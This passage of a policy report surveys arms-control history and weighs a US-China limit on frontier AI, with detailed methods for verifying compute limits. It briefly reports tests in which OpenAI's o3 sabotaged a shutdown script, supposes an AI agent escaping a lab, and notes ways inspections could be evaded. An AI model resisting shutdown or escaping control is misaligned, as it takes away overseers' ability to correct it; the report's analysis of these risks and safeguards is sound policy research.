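| SALT I, 1972 | Freeze on missile launchers, and a separate treaty capping missile defences | Satellites | Freeze ran out in 1977; United States left the defence treaty in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,250 missile launchers and bombers each | Satellites | Never took legal effect; United States abandoned its limits in 1986 |
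| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 | United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites and inspectors | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Satellites and up to 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |

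Downs and colleagues use the SALT agreements as examples of shallow cooperation. SALT I froze the number of launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. SALT II would have allowed them to increase their total weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. START I was much deeper, cutting warheads by about 40 per cent. But the Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it, so some of those cuts would probably have happened anyway.

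One violation partly supports both sides of the debate over compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow it. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then in 1989 admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The two governments kept the treaty and went on talking, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. But Washington had also said it would not conclude START while the radar stood.

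Other violations went unanswered for longer. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The end of the INF Treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but stayed in the treaty for another five years, while Russia deployed the missile.

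New START's inspections ended before its limits did. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts that in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures. Russia said it would still respect the limits. American satellites could still count Russia's silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile.

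New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Better technology for counting warheads would not have saved it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before it is useful to work out how to enforce it.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but has no inspectors. The Soviet government hid much of its secret programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

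Attempts to add verification then ran into the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for all members. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose trade secrets and research on defences against germ weapons.

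The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They visit chemical factories and watch countries destroy their stocks. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Inspectors have been much less successful at finding chemical weapons that countries don't declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces used sarin again in 2017. In 2018, months after inspectors had confirmed that Russia's declared stock was gone, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has.

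*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) helps explain why inspection is harder for germs than for chemicals. Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply built into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Agreement is hardest when both are true. A military chemical stockpile needs large tanks, specialised storage and shells, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines.

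The difference in inspection only partly explains the difference in results. Many countries had come to see chemical weapons as an expensive nuisance, and the United States had already begun destroying its own. But the Soviet Union still wanted germ weapons when it promised to give them up. Inspectors would have made the Soviet programme harder to hide, but the Soviet Union would probably not have signed a treaty that allowed inspections.

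### The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nearly every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But a country that never wanted the bomb could join without changing its plans, so simply comparing members with non-members will exaggerate the treaty's effect.

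In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann, who also studied strikes on nuclear programmes, and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this. As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, they worked in three steps:

1. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year.
2. They matched members with non-members that had similar estimates and similar circumstances.
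3. They compared how often the countries in each group pursued nuclear weapons.

Countries outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14 per cent estimated for countries inside it.

Matching works only for differences that researchers can measure. The most important difference is what leaders privately intend, and leaders who want a bomb have good reason to hide that intention. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can fully separate the treaty's effect from the reasons countries join. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

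The estimate also cannot show how the treaty works. Members accept inspections, but those caught cheating risk sanctions or worse, and the United States began making its sanctions threats credible in the same decade that many countries joined. The treaty probably restrained some governments, but it is much less certain that it would have done so without those threats.

### Conditions that recur

None of these agreements required good relations. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used. An analysis in War on the Rocks concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

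Each government had to expect to be worse off without a limit before it would agree to one. In 1946 Stalin thought he would soon have a bomb, and in 1955 Dulles expected the United States to outlast the Soviet economy, so neither had much reason to agree. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, and neither side could hope for a useful lead.

Rivals have agreed to unequal terms. The Washington treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states. But unequal terms lasted only while the disadvantaged country preferred them to an unrestricted arms race. Japan, for example, left the naval treaty at the end of 1936.

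Cheating also had to be slow enough, or matter little enough, for others to respond in time. A battleship took years to build, so spies had time to notice one. A few extra warheads would have changed little between countries that each had thousands. Germ weapons failed this test because a country could make them quickly and in secret, as the Soviet Union did.

Negotiators often limited the weapons they could see rather than those that worried them most, and the competition then shifted to what the treaties did not cap. After the Washington treaty capped battleships, the great navies built more cruisers. After SALT I capped launchers, both superpowers put more warheads on each missile.

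## Whether the United States and China have a bargain to strike

Inspections and penalties can enforce a bargain between two governments only if both would rather hold back together than race. For the United States and China, that depends mostly on their beliefs about how likely people are to lose control of very capable AI, whether the first country to build it would gain a decisive and lasting lead, and which country is ahead.

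### How the three beliefs combine

The table gives what a government would probably want under each combination of the first two beliefs.

| | A lead would be decisive and lasting | A lead would soon fade |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control is likely** | Joint restraint, but with great fear of holding back alone | Joint restraint, with less to fear from holding back alone |
| **Loss of control is unlikely** | To win the race, or to stop the rival from winning | Ordinary competition, perhaps with limits on misuse |

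The third belief matters most in the bottom left cell. There, a government that thinks it is ahead wants to slow only its rival, while one that thinks it is behind may welcome a limit on everyone, as long as the limit would not keep it behind permanently.

The United States and China do not seem to agree about who is ahead in AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China trails in both the most capable models and the hardware to run them. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for talks on AI because it fears Beijing is gaining the upper hand. If each government expects to come out ahead, neither has much reason to accept an agreement that would leave them even.

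The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would last. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes that the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years, and that the ensuing arms race brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. But people who expect AI to improve itself, as atomic bombs could not, think a lead in AI would grow.

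### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, and argue that anyone who holds them should want to avoid the race. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not try to settle how powerful AI will become.

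The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved suddenly, because rivals could match gradual gains. AI would also have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman think three dangers follow.

The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that shared these assumptions would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the leader finished it. The leader could avoid an attack only if the rival had not noticed what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it could win the race itself. In the first case, the leader has nobody to race against. Secrecy is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres. If the rival expects to win, the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Nor does spying help the leader, since the rival's spies would erase its lead if they could steal the work, and the rival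 would have more reason to attack if they could not.

The leader might also lose control of what it built. A system able to defeat any army could defeat its owner's army too, and researchers would have the least time to develop methods of control if the system's abilities improved suddenly. Racing would make this worse by drawing staff and computing power away from that work.

Even if the system obeyed the few people in charge of it, they could use it to overpower everyone else in their country, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end it in the United States.

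Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. They infer that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

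That conclusion depends heavily on the 0. People who want to race think that holding back alone would be ruinous, and Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that makes it so. In a less comforting example of theirs, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not, and that a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman grant that a government concerned with its own survival would then build. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. So they make a good case that both countries would be better off without a race, but not that either could easily trust the other to stay out of one.

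### Where the argument is weakest

Some scholars reject the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block all its missiles. He reasons that nobody could test such an attack in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, the case for racing loses its main premise, and so does the prediction that a rival would go to war to stop the race. Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible.

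The danger of war may also be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest because an attack would be hard to carry out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A government might still try to sabotage a few of the most important ones.

People who accept the assumption of a decisive lead do not necessarily reach Katzke and Futerman's conclusion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would reward the first country to get it wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercises are only modest evidence of how officials would behave, but they suggest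 that people fear a rival's lead more readily than they fear their own country's project.

The point about power at home has a similar weakness. It should worry American voters and members of Congress, but the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would gain that power. It is also aimed at a democracy, and Chinese leaders would not be troubled by the loss of American checks and balances. They might well worry, though, about an engineer or general who controlled a system stronger than the Communist Party.

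Two models from RAND suggest that the prospects for a bargain depend largely on the remaining danger, loss of control. In the first, incentives keep favouring faster development until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each government recognises the danger, knows that the other does, and knows that the other knows this. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) added shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI to a model of the race, and found that they could create conditions for cooperation. A private warning from scientists to one president would not be enough to bring about cooperation in either model.

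### Is AI suited to arms control?

Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because its military and civilian uses are nearly identical and it is spreading through the economy. They expect a ban on superintelligence projects to be easier. Such a project would stand out from ordinary AI work, they argue, and no economy would depend on a system that does not yet exist. They take these two criteria, distinguishability and economic integration, from Vaynman and Volpe's work on dual-use technology.

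Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. Their paper for Kreps and colleagues places AI in an arms control "dead zone", where inspectors would need access to so many military and economic secrets that governments would refuse. The volume's editors say the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Events since 2024 support Vaynman and Volpe on this point. The companies closest to superintelligence are training general-purpose models that they sell to the public, so a ban would have to distinguish dangerous training runs from those for the next commercial product. Limiting the size of training runs might avoid this problem, but it would also restrict some civilian AI.

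Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead. Its members would adopt standards, such as special hardware or verifiable watermarks, that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to markets that might otherwise exclude them. The cartel could make an arms race less frightening, but it would do much less about loss of control, since an AI system that escapes from a company's laboratory is dangerous whether or not it is marked as military.

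In the volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, and two countries that each fear theft and sabotage are unlikely to race openly.

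### Would Beijing sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, think Beijing wants an agreement because China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They expect that American courts and regulators would make American companies obey the agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They also point out that Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, only months after China's premier had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

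They put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". In their view, the United States should instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and develop its own AI as fast as it can. They think US control over these inputs could last up to ten years if the United States enforced its rules properly.

The Soviet germ weapons programme shows that the risk of cheating is real and can be large when nobody can inspect. The Soviet Union had far less room to cheat on missile launchers, because satellites could count them. Signing and cheating would also be harder for China than Dodge and Hochberg allow. They say China is short of advanced chips, so it would have to catch up in secret with fewer of them, while a limit that both countries kept would preserve the American lead. Beijing also has reason to distrust Washington,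 which left the 2015 agreement with Iran while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

The larger gap in Dodge and Hochberg's case concerns loss of control. They cite tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They say such systems are developing "a mind of their own", but never weigh this risk against their advice to go as quickly as possible. That advice is at least consistent if loss of control is unlikely, but if it is likely, following the advice would probably make the United States the first country to lose control of its AI.

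### What China says it wants

Chinese officials speak of cooperation on AI in broad terms. In May 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries needed to "work together to promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, President Xi told President Trump that they could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to China's official account, quoted in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026). Neither statement commits China to slower development, and Guo mentioned development before governance.

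How much China would give up by accepting a limit depends on whether it is trying to build AGI. CNAS considered four readings of China's policy and concluded that it was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. If Beijing is not pursuing AGI, the case for racing is weaker, because the United States would mostly be racing itself. That wouldn't make a bargain easy, though, because a government more interested in using AI throughout its economy might agree to forgo superintelligence but refuse a limit on compute that also held back its factories and hospitals.

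Scientists and policy experts from the two countries have kept up unofficial talks. A contributor to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* says these have covered loss of control as well as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. In April 2026 an American delegation travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to look for common ground on loss of control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that the delegation found some. People who join such talks are probably more worried about these risks than the officials who set policy, so their agreement is weak evidence of what either government would sign.

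In the RAND paper *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, Chase and Marcellino (2025) argue for starting with narrower common interests. Neither country wants a war that begins with a misunderstanding, and neither can protect itself alone against terrorists who use AI to make weapons of mass destruction or against autonomous AI agents that set off a crisis. They recommend expert working groups, meetings that mix officials with outsiders, and small steps to build confidence. Because the two governments can cooperate in these ways while both still intend to win the race, such cooperation is easier to reach than a limit on development, but it is also a weaker substitute for one.

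### What the two governments did in 2026

Official steps differ in how much they constrain governments. Talk commits a government only to meeting or to a general statement. Confidence-building measures make a government's conduct easier to see or a crisis easier to manage, without restricting what it may develop. A binding limit prohibits something a government could otherwise do.

At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Biden administration had held one round in Geneva in 2024. The summit's main practical results concerned trade and, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". Relations were not warm, and Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale"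 campaigns to steal American frontier AI.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks in July by arguing that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may have helped win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gave Chinese delegates a reason to say little.

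In Washington in September, the first exchange on AI took place during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word. Both say the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither mentions limits.

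CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Chinese statement still used the term "AI". One government's account of what the leaders agreed is therefore not reliable evidence of what the other thinks it accepted.

The incident channel is the most useful result so far. If an American company's AI agent escaped and broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the statements only promised to establish the channel, and a call would help only if the other side believed the caller.

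The American and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on data centres serving Chinese companies took effect. They discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

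The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding, saying in an interview that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024, by contrast, both governments had put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover more kinds of force, but it concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could comply with it while racing to superintelligence.

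| Step | Kind | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to hold talks, May | Talk | A meeting |
| Regular AI dialogue, September | Talk | Another exchange by November |
| Incident channel, September | Confidence-building, once it works | Setting up the channel |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Talk | Nothing specific |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Talk, unless the two sides write it down and define it | Human involvement in "major" military actions |
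| White House accord with companies, September | Voluntary domestic measure | Safety teams and outside auditors |

The last row involves only the United States. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

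Auditors may make American companies safer, and their findings could one day help Washington show Beijing what those companies are doing. But the accord is a weak signal of restraint because it does not require anyone to slow down, so a government determined to win the race could also have signed it.

None of these steps is a binding limit on AI development, but that does not prove that either government would refuse one. Governments that want a limit but distrust each other would begin with talks, and so would governments that want only to avoid accidents and look responsible. In September, Bessent said that the United States cannot pause because China won't, which fits both explanations. A conditional offer to accept a limit would help to tell them apart, but neither government has made one in public.

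The Center for American Progress suggests proposals that Washington could make, including an "AI red phone", which the September channel resembles. A more demanding proposal is for both sides to define in advance what kind of "genuine security threat" from frontier AI should make them slow down. Each government would then have to say what evidence would change its mind, and would learn something about the other even if the other refused.

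## Checking that limits on AI are kept

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other was keeping its word. Under a sample rule that Daley offers, each country would have to declare any training run above a stated amount of computation before starting it, and could go ahead only under monitoring. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have warning of what the other was about to build. Daley thinks the rule would best suit two governments that do not expect a small lead to last.

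Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in the American state laws. One H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would need about 2.9 million days to perform that many, so a developer with 30,000 of them would need a little over three months. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, those chips would draw 42 megawatts, roughly what 35,000 American homes use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's work into checking what a country declares and looking for what it has left out. The country may have lied about a run, misused a known data centre, or hidden a data centre. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification, so a country that cheats might have to defeat several at once. No layer can show that 10²⁶ is the right threshold, and a developer could stay under it and still build something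 dangerous. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other things a government might want to check, such as safety tests and how a developer uses a model after training it.

### Finding the chips

Under a chip registry, factories would report every AI chip they made, buyers would report where they put it, and auditors would compare the two lists. A mismatch would show that chips are missing, but not where they went. Each government could also use the lists to see how much computing power the other has and who owns it. A registry for new advanced chips would be fairly easy to set up because so few companies make them. American rules from January 2026 already make chipmakers check who their customers are, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out.

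Chips that have already left the factory are harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Investigators find only some of the smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in all, which would buy a few hundred H100s.

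Chips could also report their location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. This would reveal only a rough position. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Existing chips might need an extra processor. Beijing would also have to believe that an American chip reported its location and nothing more. It has some reason to doubt this, because Boston Global Forum's *Trump’s Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments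 of AI chips.

Governments can already use satellites and power data to look for large data centres without anyone's consent. These sites give off heat and need heavy power lines. Even private researchers can estimate their capacity from abroad. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. But images do not show what the chips are computing, and small sites are easy to miss. A building with 5,000 H100s would draw about 7 megawatts, as a factory might, and could finish the sample run in 19 months.

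Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. They also worry that a cheating party could spread one training run across many small sites. That is hard for now, since the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Inside a data centre

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres as soon as governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often make up for missing technology. But inspectors would also learn how a site is laid out and guarded, and Iran objects to inspections of its bombed nuclear sites for this reason. Counting the chips would also not show how they are used.

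Inspectors could check how many of a data centre's chip-days the operator can document. Over 90 days, 30,000 chips provide 2.7 million chip-days. If the operator can document 99 per cent of them, 27,000 are unexplained, less than 1 per cent of what the sample run needs. The operator does not have to account for every moment, as long as the unexplained time is too little for a violation. However, about 110 such data centres would have enough unexplained time for the sample run if they could combine it.

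These accounts are only as reliable as the records behind them. Security features inside the chips could log what each chip does, and some versions of these features are already common. These logs could provide the most complete record, but the inspecting country would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. Baker and colleagues think owners may need to replace insecure chips.

Separate devices avoid some of that problem. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, and a power meter shows whether the chips are using more power than the declared job requires. Engineers could fit both to existing data centres, although the strongest taps need redesigned hardware around the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that saves snapshots of a chip's memory, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design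 and test one version in under two years.

A record might still describe a harmless job while the chips did something else. Inspectors would pick pieces of the declared work at random, run them again and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the records are false, each check has a 99 per cent chance of missing them, so the chance that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are false, it takes about 3,000 checks to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records rather than the size of the job, so a small cluster can check a huge data centre.

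Re-running someone's training, however, means handling their data, code and model. Both countries would have to trust the cluster that does the checking not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a design that tries to limit how much information inspections leak. Network taps record the traffic, and the operator commits to the records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose. Computers with no outside connection then check the sample. The design keeps zero-knowledge proofs in reserve. These prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but they are still very slow. In one non-expert's test on tiny models, proving that a model had produced a given output took more than a million times as long as producing it.

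Restricting the cables between chips would expose much less, because inspectors would have to see the wiring but no code. Chips used to train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips used to answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but barely at all with anything else. At 10 megabytes a second, sending an update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours, assuming one byte per parameter, while sending a page of text would take less than a millisecond. The restriction suits data centres whose owners have promised not to train models there, though training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken it.

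Much of this equipment is still unproven. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could check AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a basic version that does not require either country to trust the other's chips.

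One proposal for checking limits on AI is to wipe the chips' memory regularly so that nobody can keep a half-trained model there. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for hiring a red team of experts to try to defeat the equipment and publish their failures as well as their successes.

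### Insiders and spies

A large secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. If each of 200 staff has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it falls to 18 per cent. These figures hold only if each person decides independently, and staff who face prison or believe in the project may all keep quiet. The Soviet Union kept the size of its germ weapons programme secret for years, despite the programme's huge staff.

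Whistleblower programmes are nearly ready to use. They need not expose much sensitive information if staff may report only violations and must do so privately to a named body. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues think better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can look for every kind of violation without permission. Their findings are less useful in a dispute, because publishing the evidence may expose its source, and others may not believe an accusation made without it. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but fill the world with false information, so human informants will matter more. It adds that counter-intelligence services may use AI to predict where spies will operate.

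### How many chips could stay hidden

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in July 2026, recommends a deal called Plan A. The United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other country could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, reports the project's estimate that the two countries could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and auditors would use the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find the rest.

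That estimate assumes that the companies give auditors access to their records and that American officials carry out the plan competently. For Huawei's chips, the sales records would come from Chinese companies, so American auditors would be relying on the companies they were checking. The project's analysis also assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and on that basis gives an 80 per cent chance that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving clear proof. A government that expected a deal might start sooner. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 already exceeded that share of the world's stock, though their share will shrink as the stock grows.

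If China has 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power and hides 1.5 per cent of the world total, it is hiding a tenth of its own. The estimate therefore does not support Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips would be under inspection.

If 1.5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were missing, those 300,000 could finish the sample run in about ten days. Locating 98.5 per cent of chips would therefore not be enough to enforce a threshold of 10²⁶. The AI Futures Project instead relies on the claim that a hidden project would be too small to overtake everyone else soon. In the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to produce AI that could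 rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage. A much more efficient way of training AI could shorten that considerably.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan's own assessment rates core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Money might fix some of that. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, put the initial hardware at under $10 billion and the increase in the cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent. Better equipment can reduce the need for trust between countries but not remove it. Friedman points out that a system its supporters call "trustless" still requires each country to trust the other's first declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring devices.

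### Missiles, uranium and AI

| | Long-range missiles | Enriched uranium | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites can count silos, but not the warheads on each missile | Large plants are visible, but small ones can be underground | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| Civilian use | Very little, apart from shared rocket technology | Fuel for power stations, mostly at low enrichment | Throughout the economy |
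| Copying | A factory must build each one | A plant must enrich each kilogram | Anyone who has the files can copy them |
| Speed of change | New types take years | The enrichment work needed for a bomb changes little | The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |

Inspectors of missiles and uranium had something physical to measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors could still tell the two missiles apart by physical measurements. But the size and appearance of an AI model's files don't show what the model can do, and tests of its abilities are still unreliable.

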